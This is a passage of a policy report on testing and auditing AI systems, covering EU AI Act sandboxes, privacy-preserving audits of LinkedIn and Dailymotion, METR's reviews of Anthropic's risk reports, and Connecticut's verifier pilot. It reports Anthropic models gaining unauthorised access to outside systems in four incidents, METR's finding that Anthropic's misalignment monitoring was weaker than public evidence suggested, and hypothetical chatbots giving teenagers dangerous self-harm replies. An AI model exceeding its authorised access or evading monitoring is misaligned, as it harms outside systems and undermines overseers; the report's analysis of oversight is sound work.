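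Six months may also be too short to detect bias. Suppose the tool recommends 72 of 200 men (36%) and 60 of 200 women (30%) for interview. The gap is six percentage points, but with samples this small the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 15 points in favour of men to three points in favour of women. A single employer may not receive enough applications in that time to settle the question.

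An authority that supervises an Article 60 test can demand information and inspect without warning, so it does not have to rely on the company's word. However, the Act does not require it to use these powers in every test, and the test produces no exit report from which other companies could learn. Companies that are confident in their product and in a hurry may prefer this route. If they do, regulators will learn least from the systems closest to release.

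The omnibus widened real-world testing in two ways. Companies may now use Article 60 for AI in products such as medical devices, as well as for the Act's list of sensitive uses. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, under national frameworks that they must notify to the Commission. These frameworks must include most of Article 60's safeguards, including consent, but they need not require registration in the EU database or reversible outputs. Reversibility is impractical for some outputs, such as a car's braking. There is less reason to omit registration, and states could require it themselves.

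### Spain's trial

Spain launched its pilot in 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and gave it a legal basis with a royal decree in November 2023. The decree opened the trial to high-risk systems. Participants had to apply requirements modelled on the draft Act, assess their own compliance and plan how they would monitor the system after release. The government wanted to see where companies struggled with these requirements before they became binding.

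The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin reports that in December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, drew on the trial to publish guidelines for complying with the Act. These are the trial's clearest result. Companies elsewhere in the EU can use them too, which helps while most of the official technical standards are missing.

Marcelin does not report that any of the 12 systems ran on real users, and a company can assess its documents, data and logging without involving any. The trial is therefore evidence that companies and a regulator can work through the Act's requirements together, but not yet that a sandbox can detect a harmful system in use. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what faults the companies or the agency found, and whether any company changed or abandoned its system as a result.

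Self-assessment also limits what the trial could find. A company that measures bias badly will usually not discover its mistake by filling in its own checklist. AESIA could have an outsider test the same companies' systems, and then compare the results with what the companies reported. Even a dozen comparisons would show which parts of a self-assessment are least reliable.

### Shared testing software

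If each country tests hiring tools in its own way, authorities will find it hard to compare results. Researchers in Luxembourg have proposed a technical solution, the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator. An authority or developer selects tests from a shared library, and the open-source software assembles a test environment with a dashboard. Other companies can add tests as plug-ins and can keep the code private.

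For the hiring tool, the authority might choose one test that compares selection rates for men and women and another that changes only the name on a CV. The design provides for tamper-evident logs and for test outputs in a common format, so that a second authority can read the results without learning a new format.

A log of this kind protects the record of the test, but it doesn't show that the company chose suitable CVs for it. It also covers only the test environment, while an individual complaint concerns what happened at the supermarket. The Act's logging rules in Article 12 would apply there, but they do not require tamper-evident storage. If a test uses private plug-ins, an authority that cannot read their code has to trust the company that wrote it.

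The Configurator still appears to be a research proposal, with no public example of a regulator relying on its results. Neither the omnibus nor the Commission's draft mentions it. However, the draft would have authorities work with the EU's existing testing facilities and publish benchmarks and testing tools from the sandboxes, provided these have proved relevant and publication would not infringe intellectual property. This leaves room for authorities to adopt shared software. The AI institutes' joint exercises suggest that matching settings and scoring code would be harder than agreeing on a common format.

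### What an exit report should prove

The Act requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products, to take exit reports and written proofs "positively into account" in order to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the draft rules, neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, and leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies.

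The hiring tool's maker assesses its own product, so it does not need to persuade a notified body. The exit report would mainly help the maker if an authority later investigated a complaint, or when selling to cautious employers.

Supporters of giving the report more weight argue that a public authority has already examined the system, and that repeating the work wastes money. They also say that companies will not stay in a sandbox for months to get a document that proves little. However, the authority advises the company as well as supervising it, so if it later treats its own report as proof of compliance, it is partly judging its own advice. A project may also cover only some of the Act's requirements, and the company can change the system soon after it leaves.

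The report should count as strong evidence on the points the authority tested, and as no evidence on the rest. If it records that the authority checked selection rates for women on 3,000 applications, a later investigator should not need to repeat that test for the same version of the tool. This requires a precise report. The draft's list of contents includes the legal requirements examined, how the parties resolved the main issues, any serious incidents and the lessons learned, but not the model version, the number of people or cases tested, or the error rates. The Act requires the report to cover the "related results", so authorities could include all three. A hash of the tested model would let an investigator check that the company is still selling the same one.

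Under the draft, an authority may publish the full report only if the company agrees, though it may publish key findings that are not confidential. Information is presumed open to disclosure unless the sandbox plan marks it as confidential. This default is sensible, but the company has a strong reason to mark anything embarrassing as confidential at the start. The EDPS also found the relationship between the two publication rules unclear, so a company that refuses to let the authority publish the full report might argue that the authority cannot publish the findings either.

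Authorities must report every year on their sandboxes, covering good practice, incidents and lessons. The Act lets them publish abstracts instead of the full reports, but the draft rules required them to publish the full reports. If the final rules kept this requirement, outsiders will at least be able to see how many incidents a sandbox had, even if every company in it refuses to release its own report.

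### Does liability keep companies away?

Some legal scholars argue that companies will avoid the sandboxes because they remain liable for harm to third parties. A start-up might not survive a single large claim, and the supervising authority does not cover the damages. The scholars suggest insurance or a compensation fund. They also note that it is unsettled whether a company that followed the agreed plan could still be found negligent.

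The company would also be liable if it tested or sold the tool outside the sandbox, so joining does not add to its liability unless the sandbox's records make it easier to sue. In other countries, companies joined the FCA's 2016 sandbox and Utah's prescribing pilots even though they remained liable in both, which counts against the critics' claim that liability deters companies from joining. Some companies may still have stayed away, but nobody counts those that never apply.

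Removing liability would leave applicants to bear any losses, though they gain least from the test and may not know why they were rejected. Insurance is better because it protects both sides. The authority could require it in the sandbox plan, and the state could pay part of the premium for small companies testing something of public value. An insurer would also have its own reasons to examine the tool closely.

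### What small companies gain

Under the Act, small companies get priority and pay no fee, though the authority may recover exceptional costs. The draft requires the authority to warn them of this before they start. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, a copy of the amended text, also requires authorities to keep procedures simple and to refer small companies to support with standards and certification. Larger companies may have to pay, and those without an office in the EU must.

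Critics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that this is enough, because small firms may lack the lawyers and compliance staff to apply and then deal with months of supervision. Their concern about time is reasonable. If the authority takes three months to decide, the test lasts six and the exit report takes two, the process takes 11 months, plus the time needed to agree the plan. A company with enough cash for a year cannot wait that long unless it can keep selling something else.

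The best evidence that sandboxes benefit firms is still the funding study of the FCA's 2016 sandbox, in which small and young firms gained most. That result may not apply to AI sandboxes. Unlike the firms in the study, the maker of a hiring tool needs no authorisation to start trading, so investors may care less about its exit report. Small companies probably gain most from a quick answer to a specific legal question, such as whether a change to a tool makes it high-risk. Authorities could answer such questions within weeks through a separate service, and keep the full sandbox for projects that need testing.

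### Recognition and the danger of lenient states

EU law goes further than financial regulators did in their cross-border pilots, which mostly failed. Under Article 58, participation in one state's sandbox must be "mutually and uniformly recognised" and have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If the hiring company completes a project in Spain, a Polish authority cannot dismiss it on the grounds that it happened abroad.

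Recognition covers participation in the sandbox and the resulting documents, but it does not make the tool lawful in Poland. The Polish authority could accept that the Spanish test was genuine and still ask whether the tool works on CVs in Polish or complies with Polish employment law.

If every sandbox's documents have equal legal effect, a company has a reason to choose the least demanding one. Marcelin warns that states will give their authorities unequal resources, and that developers might choose less stringent sandboxes. States may also compete for start-ups, and an authority can attract companies by scrutinising them less. Ahern names attractiveness to providers as one of three challenges for the sandboxes, alongside capacity and coordination.

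The Commission's rules limit differences between sandboxes by setting common criteria and minimum contents for plans and reports. Authorities must coordinate and report to the AI Office, and the draft also requires them to tell the Office when they end a project early because its risks could not be reduced. Exit reports also have limited legal weight, which makes a lenient one less valuable. The sandboxes should therefore be equally strict before the reports are given more weight.

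Only one sandbox was working in May 2026, so companies had little choice of where to apply, and there is no evidence yet that authorities are competing to be lenient. A shortage of staff may be the more immediate danger. An authority with two AI specialists may approve weak plans because it cannot examine them properly. The AI Office could look for both problems by comparing how often each sandbox rejects applications, asks for changes or suspends a test. It could start with any authority that never does any of these, although that authority may have unusually good applicants.

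On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, alongside its proposed European Innovation Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, although it looks like a modest, non-binding exercise in coordination. Member states agreed the text in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

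The recommendation asks states to set clear rules on who may take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information and how a product leaves the sandbox. It also calls for procedures to stop harmful experiments and encourages cross-border sandboxes, with the authorities agreeing how to divide responsibility. Unlike the AI Act's sandboxes, those under the recommendation may temporarily exempt participants from particular legal requirements.

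States can ignore a recommendation, so it will not stop a government that wants to use weak supervision to attract companies. The recommendation's most useful part may be the guidance on collecting and analysing results. If two countries record the same facts about their hiring-tool tests, such as the number of applicants, the selection rates and the changes that followed, a third country could use the data to decide how much to trust each sandbox.

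## How outside auditors gained access to private systems

The EU's market surveillance authorities can demand a company's records by law. Researchers and private auditors usually have no such power, so they can check only what the company agrees to show them.

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, because their logs contain personal data and a competitor could use a stolen model. The verifier may also need to keep its test questions secret, partly so that the developer can't train its model on them. A government institute that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may not be allowed to show the developer its questions.

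*OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes three traditional ways to audit a model. The auditor can take a copy, but running it may need a lot of computing power, and the copy may differ from the version in use. The auditor can work on the company's premises, but this limits who can do the audit and when. Or the company can build an interface for auditors, but then the company decides what kinds of question it can answer. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the case study, makes software that lets the auditor send code to the data and get back only the result.

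### The Christchurch Call pilot

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. A government report later found that online content had helped radicalise him. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised, among other things, to examine whether algorithms steer users towards violent extremist content, a question that depended on evidence in the platforms' private logs.

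In September 2022 the leaders of New Zealand and the United States announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership of the two countries, Microsoft and Twitter. The original plan was to audit systems at Twitter and Microsoft, according to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023). By the time the first phase ended in November 2023, OpenMined had installed its software at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The 14 months between the announcement and the end of that phase included the time spent building the software.

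Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the audit of Dailymotion worked:

1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. The company gave the researchers mock data, so that they could write and try out their code.
3. The researchers sent Dailymotion the code, their research question and an explanation of the method.
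4. Dailymotion reviewed the request and let the code run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the result without ever seeing the data.

This arrangement spared both sides an extensive legal review. Four researchers, three in the US and one in the UK, used it to analyse more than 80 million records from the two platforms.

### A budget for questions

A result can still give away personal data. Suppose researchers ask a bank how many loan applicants it refused last month, then ask again but leave out anyone born on 3 May 1961. If only one applicant has that birthday and the second number is one lower, the researchers know the bank refused that person.

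Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answers. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For any two sets of data that differ by one person, no answer may be more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.11, so an answer reveals very little about any one person. For a count, software can meet this limit by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 here. A true count of 40,000 refusals might come out as 40,008, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose, but a true count of 12 might come out as 3 or 25.

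Each answer also uses up part of a privacy budget. With a total budget of 1, the researchers could ask ten questions at 0.1 each before the server stopped answering. According to OpenDP, which supplied the software for adding noise, LinkedIn required differential privacy and its own data managers set the budget. A company can therefore restrict an audit by setting a small budget, without rejecting any particular question.

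The noise makes rare harms especially hard to detect. An audit like this could easily miss an algorithm that steered 12 users towards terrorist videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists research questions about job postings on LinkedIn, suggestive videos on Dailymotion, and how fairly each platform distributes recommendations, but none that mention extremist content. Trying new software on easier questions first was reasonable, but the pilot did not answer whether algorithms steer users towards such content, which was the question that led to the Christchurch Call.

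### What the researchers found

The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The top 10% of its videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn distributed its content more evenly. Without a standard for how concentrated recommendations should be, the 75% figure does not show that anything is wrong.

LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data, each recording the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenMined researchers, reports that technology, finance and law were over-represented two to three times compared with their share of US employment. The researchers present this as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases", but the evidence is weak because bankers may post on LinkedIn more than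 builders do. To detect bias in the algorithm, they would need to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen.

The mock data also led to unexpected problems when the researchers switched to the real data, which was larger and messier and contained many extreme values. They had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests, a serious drawback when each request can use up privacy budget and the company's time. Even so, Wagh and colleagues say the LinkedIn study would have been impossible without mock data.

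The researchers could study the platforms without relying on the companies to report the results, but they still had to trust the companies to load complete and genuine logs. Beers and Toner suggest that later versions could stop a company from deleting logs or swapping the audited model for another. Publishing a hash of each day's log before the audit would also let the researchers' code detect later changes to the log. Neither OpenMined's announcement nor Beers and Toner's article reports that LinkedIn or Dailymotion changed an algorithm because of the results.

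Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. This is fair for questions about averages in a log. But both companies in the pilot took part willingly and could refuse any request, so Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. They cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

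### Keeping the test secret too

Dailymotion could read the researchers' code before it ran. In a later trial, OpenMined tried to keep both the model and the test questions secret. The participants were Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied a set of biology questions. Both went into a trusted execution environment, which ran only code that both sides had approved. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

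The trial was a rehearsal with public material. The model treated as secret was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from a public collection. Beers and Toner say researchers have solved the fundamental problems, but they expect the method to need significant engineering work before it can handle the largest models. Whether anyone uses the method could depend on that work, because the Cambridge prototype described earlier ran slowly even with a small modern model.

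Mutual secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the AI institutes' joint exercises, teams exchanged code and logs and found out why their scores differed. A developer who cannot read the questions may be unable to show that a faulty one caused a bad score. The two sides could let a trusted third party review disputed answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

This kind of software can count events or calculate a score, but a person has to read internal documents and question staff to judge whether a company has good grounds for calling its models safe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done this at several AI companies.

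METR's work with Anthropic has grown since the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the public version.

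In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

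The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

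### More access, more redaction

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent just over eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

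They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider given only the company's final number would not have known how much it depended on the method of analysis.

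The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

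The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, since details of faster research methods are valuable to competitors, but outsiders cannot tell whether every redaction fits that reason. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

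### Did the reviews change anything?

METR's involvement appears to have affected Anthropic's public reports. In spring 2026 METR wrote two versions of a review of the company's February risk report, one on the existing text and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The later version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), still criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

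An investigation into security tests provides stronger evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

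Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the missing transcripts, because they had to assemble a set for someone else. As the episode shows, an outsider can receive an incomplete set without anyone intending to deceive, so a verifier should ask how a company searched its records as well as what it found.

### Levels of assurance

A light review of one report and eleven weeks inside a company both count as third-party work, but they justify different degrees of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from mostly examining a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

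Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for companies with the most advanced AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach Level 2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on a company's statements and a broader assessment of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

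By this standard, METR's October review was at most Level 1, because it relied on a single document that the company had written. The November assessment had access closer to Level 2, but it focused on one question rather than the whole company. Neither review could have ruled out deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For instance, METR's conclusions about the models Anthropic had in July should not reassure anyone about a more capable model released later. Many of the 48 people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, so some of them could benefit if companies adopt it. The scale is still useful because it would stop a company from presenting a light review as a full audit.

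### Four kinds of independence

An auditor can be independent of the company in its funding, access, methods or publication, but not necessarily in all four.

| | Christchurch Call pilot | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, pledged $500,000 to the research | METR took no payment but used free AI credits from Anthropic |
| Access | The companies provided the data and could refuse any request | Anthropic voluntarily gave METR internal data and interviews |
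| Method | The researchers wrote the code, and the companies approved it | METR did its own analysis of the company's data |
| Publication | Only results within the companies' privacy limits could leave the server | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious financial conflict, but it accepts AI credits, which can be worth a lot. Its inquiry into a security incident involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Credits are less of a temptation than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with them, but a company that supplies them can limit how much an investigator examines. It would be safer for a foundation or an industry fund to buy the credits. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose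 all financial relationships, and call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Auditors can also have social ties to the companies they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed this, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify auditors with such ties. The concern is reasonable, although METR has still criticised Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

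The Christchurch pilot had a similar problem. All four people who wrote its technical report appear as OpenMined researchers in the 2025 paper by Wagh and colleagues. They were outsiders to LinkedIn and Dailymotion but, at least by 2025, not to OpenMined, whose software the pilot was testing. This makes their account of the software's success less independent than their findings about the platforms.

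Access is the weakest point in both cases, because the companies granted it voluntarily. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He is right about this difference, since an AI company can decline to renew an agreement after a critical report, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The new access is still considerably better than reading one internal report, and it could show a legislature what a compulsory scheme would need.

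Auditors had the most freedom in choosing their methods. METR could try alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores and publish the range of results. The Christchurch researchers also designed their own analyses, but a company that dislikes a question can reject it during code review. In the OpenAI inquiry, METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. It may share that model's blind spots, so the investigators should have people or another company's model check a sample of its work.

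The terms for publication have improved. Anthropic could have blocked the October review altogether, while Akinai reports that it has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the new arrangement, though it can still redact confidential evidence. The right to disclose redactions lets readers know when a conclusion depends on something they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Regulators could then check whether the redactions protect trade secrets or hide embarrassing findings, without making the secrets public.

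## Connecticut's pilot of state-approved verifiers

METR could review Anthropic's models only because the company agreed, and no public authority had judged whether METR was fit for the work. Connecticut plans a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five private bodies to check AI models from October 2027. Recent US state laws call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Companies volunteer for a check, and a company that passes can tell a jury so if someone sues it over certain kinds of harm.

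### The idea behind it

The theory comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who proposed it in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that legislatures lack the speed and expertise to turn broad aims into technical requirements. They add that if legislatures leave this task to industry, private companies end up deciding how much harm is acceptable, a choice that belongs to elected governments.

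Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the market must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than safety, because the government sets the standard, audits the results and can revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark expect the fees to attract engineers and investors who would otherwise work on building AI.

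Fathom, a nonprofit that takes money from philanthropists but not corporations, promotes voluntary verification. Companies that choose to have their products verified get a seal of approval and some help in court. Under the text of the Connecticut law, applicants propose the safety goals, and the state approves or rejects their applications. Fathom instead describes the law as having the state set the goals and the verifiers work out how to test for them. Hadfield described it in similar terms when it passed.

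### The current text

The pilot's legal basis is section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). That section replaced section 33 of *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which lawmakers had passed earlier in the same session. Summaries of section 33 are therefore out of date, although much of the wording is the same.

| | Section 33 (repealed) | Section 47 |
|---|---|---|
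| Takes effect | 1 July 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Pilot ends | 30 June 2030 | 31 March 2031 |
| Minimum auditing standards | Set in an agreement between the state and each verifier | Set by each verifier |
| Evaluation due | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

The third row shows the most important change. Under section 33, the Department of Consumer Protection would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each verifier, defining the harms in scope and the minimum standards. Section 47 doesn't provide for such an agreement, so the department's main chance to influence a verifier's standards is when it decides on the application.

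The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", which means without a guaranteed budget. It may approve no more than five verifiers. Each applicant has to describe:

- the harms it wants to prevent and the risks it will check
- the acceptable level of each risk
- metrics for each risk, with target levels and the data behind them
- how it will keep checking a model after the first verification
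- how its methods relate to guidance from bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)
- its procedures for requiring corrections and for suspending or revoking a verification
- its staff's qualifications, its governance and its policies on conflicts of interest.

The list is demanding, but the law gives no criteria for judging the answers. If eight organisations apply, section 47 gives the department no method for choosing five.

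An approved verifier shares data with the department and sends it an annual report. It must have a procedure for rechecking a model after a material change, for example to the training data, intended use or deployment setting. It must also require the companies it verifies to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public". The law does not define this phrase or require anyone to publish test results. It also does not specify who pays the verifier or how much access the verifier gets to the company's logs, both of which matter a great deal in audits.

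Section 47 also refers throughout to AI models, although a fault in a chatbot's filters or age check can harm a user too. The clause on material changes mentions the setting in which people use a model, so lawmakers probably intended verifiers to test more than the model itself. The department should make this clear in its application form.

The department's commissioner may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if the verifier uses an ineffective or misleading process, breaks the law's conditions, or is not independent, or if keeping it in the pilot would not be in the public interest. The commissioner may also do so when a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent, provided that the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. This condition is reasonable because even a good test will sometimes pass a model that later causes harm. The law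 has no rule on whether a company's verification stays valid after its verifier loses approval.

### What the company gets in court

Suppose a teenager comes to harm after long conversations with a chatbot, and her parents sue the company. If an approved verifier had checked the chatbot's model, the company could offer this as evidence, but only if the lawsuit concerns a risk within the state-approved scope. A check for dangerous dieting advice, for example, would not help in a lawsuit about a different risk.

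In a private lawsuit like this one, section 47 does not specify how much weight the jury should give the verification. The parents' lawyers could argue that the test was too easy. In a case brought by the state's attorney general or a state agency, the company cannot use the verification at all.

The evidence counts only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The pilot is also meant to cover data privacy, but a company verified for privacy would get a seal of approval and no legal benefit. Even in injury and property cases, the benefit may be modest, since a court might have let the company describe relevant outside testing anyway.

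A company loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. According to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the evidence is then inadmissible, but the wording of the law is less clear. Under the law, the rules on evidence "shall not apply" to such a company. Those rules include the ban on using a verification against the attorney general, so a literal reading would lift the ban for the companies that least deserve it. A court would probably reject this reading, but the legislature could easily fix the text before the pilot starts.

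### An application for a chatbot used by minors

Suppose a testing company applies to verify chatbots that teenagers use. One risk is that a teenager mentions self-harm and the chatbot replies dangerously. The applicant proposes that this should happen no more than 1% of the time. The meaning of that limit depends on several other choices, which the law leaves to the applicant.

The applicant first has to define a dangerous reply. In a test of 1,000 simulated conversations, a chatbot might give dangerous information in four, and in another 56 give none but fail to suggest that the teenager seek help. The chatbot passes with a failure rate of 0.4% if only the first group counts as dangerous, but fails with a rate of 6% if both groups do.

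The applicant also has to decide whether the 1% applies to replies or to conversations. If one reply in 2,000 is dangerous, the rate per reply is 0.05%, well under the limit. But some teenagers talk to a chatbot for hours. If each reply carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in a 200-reply conversation is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200, or about 9.5%. The real figure could be higher, because a chatbot's behaviour can change as a conversation goes on. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of its February 2026 workshop in Paris, notes that evaluations typically use a handful of prompts, while real failures emerge over long interactions, sometimes of hundreds of turns.

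Two applicants could therefore give complete answers to every question in section 47 and run very different programmes.

| Choice | Cautious applicant | Lenient applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Dangerous information, or no suggestion to seek help | Dangerous information only |
| What the limit applies to | Whole conversations of 200 replies | Single replies |
| Acceptable failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
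| Tests needed, if none fails, for 95% confidence | About 3,000 conversations | About 300 replies |
| Next test | Every month and after every update | Once a year, or after a change the applicant considers material |

The cautious applicant would have to examine about 600,000 replies, while the lenient one would have to examine 300. Software could do most of the reading, but the cautious applicant's check would still cost far more, and both chatbots could receive verification from a state-approved body.

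The law could expose a lenient applicant because it requires the metrics to help determine whether the accepted level of risk produces "beneficial outcomes". A pass rate on simulated conversations is weak evidence of that. Complaints from parents, reports from doctors and a sample of real conversations with names removed would be better evidence. The company holds much of this information, so the verifier would need a contract that guarantees access to it.

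China has taken the opposite approach and set the limits itself. Under a Chinese technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Each set must contain at least 500 questions. The same limits apply to every company, and a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. A single limit suits some risks badly. A chatbot that answered one in 20 dangerous questions about self-harm would meet the standard. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

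Connecticut could get some of the benefit of common limits without new legislation. The commissioner can require additional information from applicants. The department could therefore ask everyone who wants to verify chatbots for minors to use the same definition of failure and report results on the same set of long conversations. It could then see which applicants set stricter limits and reject any whose limits were too loose. Verifiers could still add their own tests.

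### An early evaluation

The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028 with advice from the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute designs the criteria and reports to a legislative committee by 31 January 2029. It may consider how many companies took part, whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm, how it affected innovation, and whether the state should make it permanent. The institute's role provides some independence, although the department will still help judge its own programme.

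The timing is a more serious problem. Lawmakers delayed the start of the pilot by three months but kept the deadline for the evaluation, which leaves at most 15 months between them. If the department takes six months to approve the first verifiers, their first annual reports might not arrive until spring 2029, after the institute has reported. The institute should be able to report whether verifiers and companies want to join, but it is unlikely to know by then whether verified chatbots harm fewer teenagers than unverified ones. The pilot will run for another 27 months after the evaluation is due, and the law does not require a second evaluation at the end.

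### Virginia, California, Illinois and the UK

Virginia considered going further than Connecticut but settled for a study. An earlier version of the Virginia General Assembly's bill would have had the state's information technology agency license verifiers. The final law, published in the Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directed a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what it would cost and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. Doing the study first is sensible, because state-approved verifiers may only be guessing if no one can measure the risks.

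California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. If it redacts its annual report, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Connecticut's law has none of these rules, and its department could usefully copy them.

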